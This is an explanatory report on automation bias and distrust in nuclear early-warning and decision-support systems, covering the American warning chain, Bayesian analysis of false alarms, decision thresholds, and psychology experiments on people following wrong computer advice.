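# Distrust and Over-Reliance in Nuclear Early Warning and Decision Support

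## The nuclear warning chain and the two ways of misjudging a machine's advice

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect and assess a possible missile attack. The United States, Russia and China each run one. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems through which a state warns, directs and controls its nuclear forces. Machines do the detecting because nothing else can watch half the planet for rocket plumes. People then have to decide how much to trust the result, and a national leader at the end of the chain may have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons because of it.

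People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. A trust gap means relying on a machine less than its performance warrants, even when it does the job better than people do. In a warning centre, automation bias could help to start a nuclear war over a computer fault, while a trust gap could leave a government waiting as real warheads approached. Researchers cannot experiment on real nuclear alerts, so they draw on probability theory, laboratory studies, military samples, simulated crises, past false alarms and air defence accidents.

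### From the satellite to the president

The American chain is the best documented. It starts with six satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which detect the heat of burning rocket motors from geostationary orbit. According to Reuters' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), they and a network of smaller satellites in lower orbits can detect a launch anywhere on earth within seconds. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a fact sheet from the think tank CSIS, adds that the satellites image the earth's whole surface every ten seconds and that the system can identify a missile's type, trajectory and likely point of impact.

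Some natural events also look much like a missile launch in the infrared, so the Americans pair the satellites with ground radars, which track the missile itself in flight. The military calls this pairing dual phenomenology. It is the standard case of independent confirmation, which means checking a warning against a sensor or source that does not share the first one's faults. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, called dual phenomenology a fundamental feature of the system's design.

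The senators also described a safeguard against faulty computers. In 1980 four command posts evaluated warnings: NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles and was later succeeded by Strategic Command (STRATCOM); the Pentagon's war room; and a reserve war room in Maryland. The satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data to all four posts at once, and NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare the data on a submarine attack with NORAD's analysis of it. The radars that watched for intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's account of what those radars detected.

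The release of a 2011 STRATCOM instruction has clarified how warnings pass from the sensor to the command post. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the instruction, which later rules may have replaced. The work has three stages. Detection picks an event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination separates events that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not, and notification carries the result to the command centres. Software, an operator or both may release the first notification. The drafters accepted that operators can adjust the rate of mistaken reports but not eliminate them. They tolerated more false reports of short-range missiles in a war zone in exchange for speed, but required "unambiguous" warning of an attack on North America. They used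 that word so often that Hayes thinks it may mislead the people who rely on it.

Then the humans confer. In the days of SAC, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director immediately contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened a conference with the other posts. The director told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they may begin to move forces out of danger. A missile attack conference brings in the president.

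Watch officers were used to indications that came to nothing. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. They held four threat assessment conferences over those eighteen months, and as of October 1980 nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

Hart and Goldwater were reassured that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could order a response. A system has a human in the loop if its output has no effect until a person acts on it, but how much judgment that person exercises can vary. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. After that, the rules required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before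 alerting the crews.

### How many minutes

The minutes matter because of the policy option called launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles based on sensor readings, before the incoming warheads can destroy them. A president who planned to absorb the attack and retaliate later would have far less need to trust a computer in a hurry. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, show that planners wrote launch on warning into the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. In a 1980 memorandum, also held by the Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that short flight times made a "semi automated" warning system necessary, and that its automated parts might produce ambiguous results.

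The most detailed public timeline of the American response to a Russian land-based missile attack is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of quick-launch postures, reconstructed the response as follows.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who judges or acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket plume and transmits the data | Machines alone |
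| 4 | First report of confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | Watch teams at NORAD and STRATCOM |
| 4–9 | On medium or high confidence, calls go out to the president and advisers | Command-post staff |
| 9–10 | Briefing on the threat and the options, with a recommendation | STRATCOM commander |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | Watch teams, who confirm the attack |
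| 10–17 | Deliberation | The president, with advisers if the president wants them |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and proves their identity; the launch order goes out | The president and the Pentagon war room |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles | Launch crews |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

On this schedule the watch teams have about three minutes to reach their first verdict, and only the satellites have detected anything by then. Independent confirmation from radar arrives between minutes ten and fifteen, after the president has heard a recommendation and in the middle of the president's own seven minutes. The president also cannot count on getting second opinions. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president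 asks them to speak.

This is one expert's reconstruction of one scenario, and other scenarios allow less time. Hart and Goldwater estimated that a land-based missile would take about thirty minutes from launch to impact, and warned that a submarine's missiles could arrive sooner and knock out much of the warning system. Estimates for Russia depend on assumptions about its satellites. In *Route to Armageddon* (2022), the physicist Theodore Postol estimated that Russian leaders would have seven or eight minutes of radar warning against submarine missiles, a quarter to a third of what American leaders would have. The reference page *Early warning*, on Russia's strategic forces, gives a somewhat more favourable assessment of the satellites. Four may have been working in January 2026, probably enough to cover every likely launch area continuously, though reliable detection would probably take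 ten. For China, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) cites reports that satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes, about as fast as the American watch teams in Blair's account.

### Warnings, recommendations and the software behind them

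An early-warning system is meant to detect whether missiles are on their way and where they are headed. A decision-support system is software that assesses a situation or suggests options to a person who decides. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an essay by a retired US Air Force general, lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Early warning falls under situation monitoring. Decision support can also serve planning and monitoring, but it matters most in decision-making, where leaders assess, review and consult on whether to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that launch on warning leaves leaders minutes to decide, while in other crises they may have days or weeks.

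The two kinds of advice also differ in how people can check them. When a satellite reports a launch, radar can contradict the report ten minutes later, but no sensor can check a program's recommendation of a limited strike over a delay, and people may still disagree years afterwards about whether it was good. This makes misplaced trust in a decision-support system harder to detect, or even to define.

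In practice the two overlap. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the officers who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it. Blair reports that STRATCOM, which briefs the president on nuclear options, has over time also become more central in assessing an attack and notifying the president.

The software that produces the advice is of two broad kinds, rule-based and machine-learning. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes rule-based programs as "first wave" systems, in which a computer applies if-then rules written by experts. Militaries have used such programs in nuclear operations for decades. They work well in predictable settings but often badly in situations their designers did not foresee. A machine-learning model acquires its behaviour from training data and stores what it has learned as numerical weights.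 When a rule-based program raises an alarm, an engineer can, at least in principle, find the rule that triggered it, but a large neural network usually has no such rule.

A system is opaque when its user cannot see or check how it reached its output. Opacity is a matter of degree and depends on the user. Horowitz and colleagues warn that any automated system can grow too complex for its operators to predict, whether or not it learns. A watch officer with an opaque system cannot tell good advice from bad by looking at the reasons, and has to rely on the system's record or on some outside check.

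Machine learning can also weaken the outside check. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, examined Chinese military research on merging the readings of many sensors into a single classification of a target. Fusion reduces the effect of any one sensor's errors and keeps working if one fails. But an officer who receives one fused verdict, at high confidence, may no longer be able to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a firm rule of dual phenomenology. They infer this from published papers, without having seen China's operating procedures, and acknowledge that no outsider can judge it with high confidence. Their point about fused verdicts applies to any country that builds such a system.

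### Trusting too little and trusting too much

Horowitz and colleagues treat the trust gap and automation bias as competing risks that anyone adopting an autonomous system has to balance. They say a trust gap exists when people will not rely on a machine for work that humans normally do, even though it has beaten humans on benchmark tests of that work. Automation bias occurs when people who believe a system works become more willing to surrender their judgement to it, even when there is evidence that it may be wrong in the case at hand.

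Horowitz and colleagues count unwillingness to deploy a good system among the effects of a trust gap, so a trust gap can do harm before a system ever reaches the warning room, while automation bias can occur only once a system is in use. They also describe people as slow to trust a machine at first and too ready to defer to it later, so the same crew could make both errors with the same equipment. Algorithm aversion, a narrower term, is the experimental finding that people reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is better. It is one source of a trust gap, and another possible source is a military service's attachment to its old ways of working.

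*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias: commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act on a problem because the machine gave no alert. Omission errors are easy to overlook in the nuclear case, where most of the worry is about false alarms. But Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Officers who heard of such an attack from another source but stood down because their screens were empty would be making an omission error.

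Advice can be correct or wrong, and people can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes. The examples below are invented, except the one that names a person.

| | People follow the advice | People reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is correct** | The computer reports a missile attack, the radars agree, and the watch team reports high confidence in time for the president to decide | The computer reports a real submarine launch, but the watch team blames a software fault it remembers from last month, and the bombers stay on the ground |
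| **The advice is wrong** | The computer takes sunlight on high cloud for a launch, and the watch team reports high confidence although the radars show nothing | The computer reports missiles that do not exist, and the watch officer reports a malfunction, as Stanislav Petrov did in the Soviet Union in 1983 |

An omission error fits in the same table if silence counts as advice. When the screen stays empty during an attack, the system is in effect reporting that nothing is coming, and officers who stand down have followed wrong advice.

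Automation bias and the trust gap concern how much people rely on a system compared with how much its accuracy justifies, so they can't be identified simply by looking at the two cells of the table where things go badly. Those cells record only how a single case turned out. Suppose a warning system has an excellent record, nothing contradicts it tonight, and it is wrong. The officers who believed it got the answer wrong, but they were not necessarily biased. Suppose another team dismisses every alarm from the same system out of a general dislike of computers, and tonight's alarm happens to be false. They got the answer right by luck, but they still have a trust gap. By the same standard, a crew that ignores a radar known to report the moon as a missile shows no trust gap, and following a good system is not a sign of automation bias.

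The standard here is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its actual accuracy in the situation justifies. Accuracy has to be judged for the particular situation. Foreign missile tests give the warning crews regular practice and show whether the satellites can see a rocket, but they cannot show how often an alarm of a mass nuclear attack would be true. No such attack has ever happened, and every such alarm so far has been false. How far to believe the next one depends on the quality of the sensors and the base rate, which is the probability of an attack before the warning came.

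## How much a warning should be believed: base rates, error costs and changing trust

Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, combines the quality of the sensors and the base rate into one number, the probability that an alarm is real. Some alarms come from attacks that the system has detected, and the rest are false alarms on days without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is the share of all alarms that come from attacks:

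P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(alarm | attack) is the probability of an alarm given that an attack is under way. P(attack) is the base rate, which statisticians also call the prior.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, or about one attack every 2,700 years. A million such days would bring about one attack, which the system would almost certainly report, and about a thousand false alarms. An alarm on a calm day therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

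Now suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack is one in a hundred each day. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about ten false alarms, so an alarm from the same satellite would now be 91% likely to be real.

A single figure for a system's accuracy does not show this difference. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explains automation bias with an algorithm that is right 80% of the time but that people treat as if it were right 95% of the time. Even a correct percentage can mislead when the event is rare. The satellite in the example gives the right answer on 99.9% of calm days, but nearly all its alarms are false. A broken satellite that never raised an alarm would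 be right on 99.9999% of all days. An officer who took "99.9% accurate" to mean that an alarm was 99.9% likely to be real would overestimate that likelihood about a thousandfold.

The effect of a second sensor is easier to calculate using odds. An alarm is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellite, and their false alarms have no causes in common. If the radar also raises an alarm, it multiplies the odds by another 990, and the probability of an attack on the calm day rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

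But the officer would also see two sensors agree if the data from both passed through the same faulty software, so that the radar repeated half of the satellite's false alarms. The radar's alarm would then be only about twice as likely in an attack as in a false alarm from the satellite (0.99 ÷ 0.5), and it would raise the probability of an attack on the calm day from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | After a satellite alarm | After alarms from the satellite and an independent radar | After alarms from the satellite and a radar that repeats half its false alarms |
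|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% |

Slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) summarise a 1987 analysis by Carter that reached the same conclusion. Redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports at the same time, but if they share a failure mode, the system "may defeat itself". Disagreement between independent sensors should also change how much a warning is believed. If the radar in the example should have detected the missiles by now and has not, the probability of an attack on the crisis day falls from 91% to about 9%. The later discussion of remedies covers how well warning systems keep their sensors independent in practice.

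### Where the prior comes from

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) collects the public American figures for some of these inputs from 1977 to 1983. Each year, the command posts held between 43 and 255 conferences over possible threats and either zero or two of the more serious threat assessment conferences. There were six of these serious alarms in the seven years, somewhat more than in the example.

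The prior has no such record behind it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, treats probability as a degree of belief and acknowledges that the numbers may be "fuzzy" because the evidence for them is so thin. According to a study of nuclear war risk from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, judgments about whether deterrence is reliable usually rest on intuition. In the table, a lone alarm is probably false if the prior is one in ten thousand and probably true if it is one in a hundred, and the historical record can't establish which figure is right for a crisis. Even at one in a hundred a day, a thirty-day crisis would pass without an attack about 74% of the time, so the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is consistent with either figure.

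NORAD had to give some weight to the prior probability of an attack. The supplement to the 2013 paper, *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence report. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so one type of sensor was enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might be behind an unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated the failure as a sign of attack.

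Believing an alarm more readily in a crisis is sound Bayesian reasoning. But the rule treated a vague judgment about tension as equivalent to a sensor reading, so one false alarm could then complete the case for an attack. Blair saw this as the danger in the formula.

### False alarms against missed attacks

Signal-detection theory describes the trade-off between missed missiles and false alarms. An infrared sensor measures brightness. Missiles are usually brighter than the background, but some are dim and sunlight on cloud is sometimes very bright, so the two ranges overlap. Someone has to choose the cutoff brightness above which the system raises an alarm. A lower cutoff catches more missiles but also lets sunlight set off more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better sensor or more information.

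The rule for combining sensors, like a cutoff, trades false alarms against missed attacks. In the example of the satellite and the independent radar, a rule that requires both to report an attack gives a false alarm on one day in a million but misses 2% of attacks. If a report from either one is enough, the system misses one attack in ten thousand but gives a false alarm about every 500 days.

Barrett and colleagues built this choice into their model of accidental war. They assumed that the United States and Russia require both satellite and radar evidence before launching in calm times, but accept either in a crisis because waiting for both uses up the time left to decide. They acknowledge that outsiders dispute when either country would follow such rules, and that planners may deliberately maintain the uncertainty. In an older study of a looser rule, launch on warning, Wallace, Crissey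 and Sennott (1986) estimated from NORAD's false-alarm data in *Accidental Nuclear War* that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Leaders might still decline to act on such an alarm.

### How sure is sure enough

Even a correct probability does not settle what to do. Let p be the probability of an attack once all the alarms are in. Someone who acts when there is no attack pays the cost of a false alarm, and someone who holds back during an attack pays the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × cost of false alarm, and the expected cost of holding back is p × cost of miss. Acting is the better choice once p is greater than

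p* = cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, p* is 50%. It rises to 99% if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, and falls to 1% if the reverse is true. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies a similar test to decisions about war in general, and concludes from data on past wars that deaths on the scale of a nuclear war pose a growing risk even though they are becoming less likely.

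Each possible response has its own threshold. A 0.1% chance that an alarm is real is easily enough to justify waking a general, since that does almost no harm if the alarm is false, but it is nowhere near enough to justify launching missiles. This is a good reason for the American system's staged conferences. It also makes sense of Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983. Horowitz and colleagues recount that Petrov put the odds of a real strike at 50/50 and still reported a malfunction, which was reasonable if he thought falsely reporting an attack would be worse than failing to report a real one.

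The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) studies an analyst who has seen some signals of an attack and must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for more information. On Blair's timeline, a president who waits for the radars gets much better evidence but has fewer minutes left to use it.

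### Why the costs are in dispute

Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake, and everyone agrees that the harm would be enormous. People disagree about how much a government would lose by not launching when the warning is correct. Launching on warning does not stop the warheads already on their way, so a government that waits loses only the difference between retaliating at once with everything it has and retaliating later with whatever survives.

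Critics of launch on warning think this difference is small. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) points out that American submarines at sea are not vulnerable to attack, so there is no comparable pressure to launch their missiles on warning. It concludes that the option of rapid launch adds to the risk of a mistaken attack "with no appreciable benefits to national security". In a statement reported by Common Dreams (2015), American and Russian generals argued that both countries' forces are designed to withstand a first strike and still retaliate. If the critics are right, p* is so close to 100% that hardly any warning could justify a launch.

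The case for keeping the option to launch on warning rests on deterrence. Podvig (2006) opposes relying on warning but sets out this case in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*. If a country can launch its missiles before an attack lands, retaliation is more certain, which should discourage the attack. The country also has less reason to fire vulnerable missiles first. Podvig quotes an American policy document, according to which the United States does not rely on launch on warning, but its ability to launch on warning complicates Russian planning and "enhances deterrence".

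This benefit depends on what an enemy expects, and it exists before any alarm sounds. The formula for p* covers only a single decision, so it leaves the benefit out. A government could, without contradiction, want its enemies to think its threshold is low while keeping the real one very high.

The consequences of each error also differ between countries. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry first about a false warning, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because they fear a sudden strike could disarm them. A state with few survivable weapons has more to lose from a miss, so by the formula it should accept weaker evidence. Horowitz and colleagues also cite the political scientist Scott Sagan on the "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear organisations must always be ready to launch but never launch by accident or without authority. Sagan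 considers it effectively impossible to do both.

### Testing for an attack that has never happened

The example took the satellite's detection rate as given. In practice, engineers can measure only part of what the calculation needs. Every quiet day tests the false-alarm rate, and foreign missile tests give some check on detection. But nobody has observed how a warning system performs during a mass attack by an enemy trying to blind or deceive it, and there are few observations of how often it gives false alarms in a nuclear crisis. Tests of a system's parts may make people too confident in the whole. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, makes this criticism of STRATCOM's methods for estimating the reliability of nuclear command and weapons, and thinks they may give commanders false confidence.

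Machine learning makes the gap more serious, because a model needs examples for training as well as testing. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train any attack-detection algorithm on simulated data, which increases the risk of a flaw in the algorithm. A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, so a rare reflection off high cloud could be missing from both the training data and the test data. The model would then pass its test but might fail the first time such a reflection appears.

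Horowitz also gives the best reply to this worry. In the Texas National Security Review interview, he points out that human watch officers train on the same simulated data. A missile launch is also a fairly discrete event for an algorithm to learn, and the algorithm should be compared with whatever did the job before, which may have made more mistakes. I find no similarly reassuring argument for software that predicts an attack before any missile is launched.

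Horowitz and colleagues stress that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably indicates a coming first strike. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears an attack. A machine learning system could at best flag something as unusual, while human analysts can use context to judge what an adversary intends.

Statisticians can estimate the probability of something that has never happened, but the estimates are very uncertain. Barrett and colleagues needed the probability, p, that leaders would launch in response to a serious false alarm. They started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n alarms without a launch, the probability distribution becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which has an average of 1 ÷ (n + 2). For calm periods they counted one case, Russia's alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, so the average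 estimate was one in three. For crises they had no cases, so every value remained equally likely. Their final 90% range for the yearly probability of a war caused by a false alarm ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350.

### How trust may change as a technology matures

People have to decide how far to trust a warning system without these numbers, and their trust may change for reasons unrelated to the system's accuracy. Horowitz proposes a three-stage model that compares how effective people think a technology is with how effective it really is. In the automation bias period, people think the technology is more effective than it is, and users stop looking for errors. In the trust gap period, disappointment or accidents have lowered expectations while the technology has kept improving, so people trust it too little. In the calibrated period, knowledge and experience bring expectations into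 line with the technology's actual effectiveness.

The model borrows from the Gartner hype cycle, a business account of how enthusiasm for a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and settles on a "plateau of productivity". Horowitz argues that hype does little harm if the disappointment comes before anyone fields the system. The greatest danger to nuclear stability, in this account, comes when a military fields an immature system and believes in it. Horowitz illustrates the trust gap with the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.

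Distrust of faster software could contribute to an accidental war. If the software would give officers time to expose a false warning, those who refuse to use it are more likely to miss the error.

Horowitz calls the model notional and concedes that there is not yet evidence to show how AI will affect nuclear stability. Some technologies skip the cycle. MP3 and DVD players, for example, improved slowly and steadily, and expectations rose with them. Early accidents can also turn a bureaucracy against a technology and keep it from ever reaching the calibrated period. Later experiments show that individuals differ too, partly according to how much they know about AI. The order of the stages is also uncertain, since Horowitz and colleagues put distrust first in 2019.

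Calibration also needs feedback, and a warning crew never finds out how its system handles a real attack. Podvig concluded from this kind of problem that the American system could be more likely than Russia's to cause a mistaken launch, even if it produced fewer false alarms. The American system has a reputation for reliability, so its operators might not question a false but credible warning. Russia's system had decayed since the Soviet collapse, and its operators had probably learned to doubt it.

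The rate of mistaken launches is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people act on one. An upgrade that halved the false alarms but made people three times as likely to act on them would raise the risk by half. Podvig feared that a one-time repair of the Russian system would have this kind of effect, because confidence in the system would jump before operators had the experience to adjust that confidence. This is a conjecture about psychology, but a purely technical assessment of an upgrade would miss the risk he describes.

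Horowitz similarly suggests that a small trust gap might be a useful hedge against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. Some of this apparent trust gap is good calibration, since an officer who doubts a lone alarm on a calm day is giving the base rate its proper weight. Doubt beyond that point protects against false alarms but makes a missed attack more likely. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error would do, which is disputed.

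## Laboratory experiments on following wrong automated advice

In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying airliners, psychologists working with NASA tested whether people would follow a computer's wrong advice when the right answer was available to them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Their participants knew that their other instruments were perfectly accurate, an advantage that no watch officer has.

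### The flight simulator experiment

In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each worked alone at a computer. They had to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, using a joystick, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a coloured marker on a map. They also had to watch four gauges, pressing a gauge's button when it entered its red zone and a reset button when three did so at once. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and displayed the action to take.

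Each session had 100 events over a little more than an hour of simulated flying. The aid missed six events and displayed a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers warned the students that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student who noticed that the aid conflicted with the gauges or the map therefore had no reason to follow the aid.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid displayed a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

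| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" follows from the other averages by subtraction. Overall the aid helped, because the students got about eleven more answers right on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. On these figures, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about a fifth of events, assuming the students kept relying on it as much. But this calculation counts every mistake equally, which would make no sense in a warning centre.

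The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Horowitz's illustration of automation bias, in which people overestimate an algorithm's accuracy, therefore does not fit them. Beliefs about accuracy did matter to some extent, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. But telling the average student the aid's true accuracy would have raised their opinion of it.

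### Professional pilots

Trained pilots also acted on false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five indicators besides the computer's alert would show an engine fire. They then had the computer report a nonexistent fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

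The participants knew the right rule but did not apply it. This matters for nuclear warning because much of the protection against false alarms depends on officers applying rules they know, such as comparing one source of data with another.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot could thus sincerely report having confirmed a fire that only the computer had indicated. If watch officers make the same mistake, an officer asked in a conference whether other evidence supports a warning could sincerely but wrongly say yes. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempt to create accountability had no significant effect.

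Published accounts of this research do not fully agree. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), lists a 1997 study by Mosier's group with omission errors at 55% and no commission errors. The absence of commission errors is hard to reconcile with nearly every pilot shutting down a healthy engine, though the omission figure is close to the students' 41%. In a separate study that Aviation Today describes, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the problem shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Kahn and colleagues likewise concluded from an aviation case study that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users.

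### Choosing a missile in a hurry

In these cockpit experiments the computer reported a fact that people could check. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a computer that recommended a choice, which is closer to a decision-support system. The US Navy was then designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. The controller would have to quickly pick one of as many as 128 missiles, which would differ in fuel, warhead and existing target.

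Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, passed a quiz and then made two such choices on paper. Each time they had a table of missiles and targets that showed the time left to redirect each missile. In one trial the table also had symbols showing how an algorithm ranked three candidate missiles by suitability for the target. For half the students, the briefing for that trial included intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its top choice wrong.

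The rankings made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students given a wrong ranking chose the right missile significantly less often than students given a right one (p = 0.024, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two groups were alike). Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid could bias its users. They decided that the software in the next prototype should rule out missiles that could not do the job but not recommend one of the rest.

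Cummings and Guerlain's evidence for the bias is weaker than Skitka's. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder regardless of the ranking. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect. They point to a clearer comparison by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who studied pilots dealing with ice in flight. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate computer advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

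The Tomahawk test captures a problem specific to decision support. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, but its advice was wrong because it lacked information that a person in the room had. A program that advises a president could fail in the same way, with no malfunction for an engineer to find, if it had no access to a diplomatic message that had just arrived.

### Why people follow wrong advice

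Psychologists have proposed several explanations. The simplest is that people save effort. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and reading an instruction is easier than scanning four gauges. The students' omission errors fit this explanation, because those with the aid missed events that the others nearly always caught. But the aided students reported working just as hard as the others, and their joystick tracking was no better, so any effort they saved on the gauges did not show up in either measure.

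Another explanation is that a prominent message draws attention away from the raw data. Skitka described automated aids as psychologically "loud". If so, a person can work hard and still not look at the gauge that contradicts the message.

People may also look at contrary evidence and discount it because they think the computer is smarter than they are. Aviation Today suggests that pilots who have not been following events closely may doubt themselves before they doubt the machine.

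The last explanation is shared responsibility. People tend to make less effort when others are responsible for the same task, and they may treat a computer as another member of the team. In the simulator experiment, students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered this question after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

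Skitka devised a test to distinguish failing to look at contrary evidence from looking at it and discounting it. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students were given both reports and a stated reliability for each source, such as 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges. They chose which engine to shut down under each of 18 combinations of reliability and risk.

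Automation bias disappeared, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not check the other evidence. If the students had regarded the computer as an authority, they should have favoured it here too. Some individuals consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, but no personality trait predicted this across all of Skitka's scenarios.

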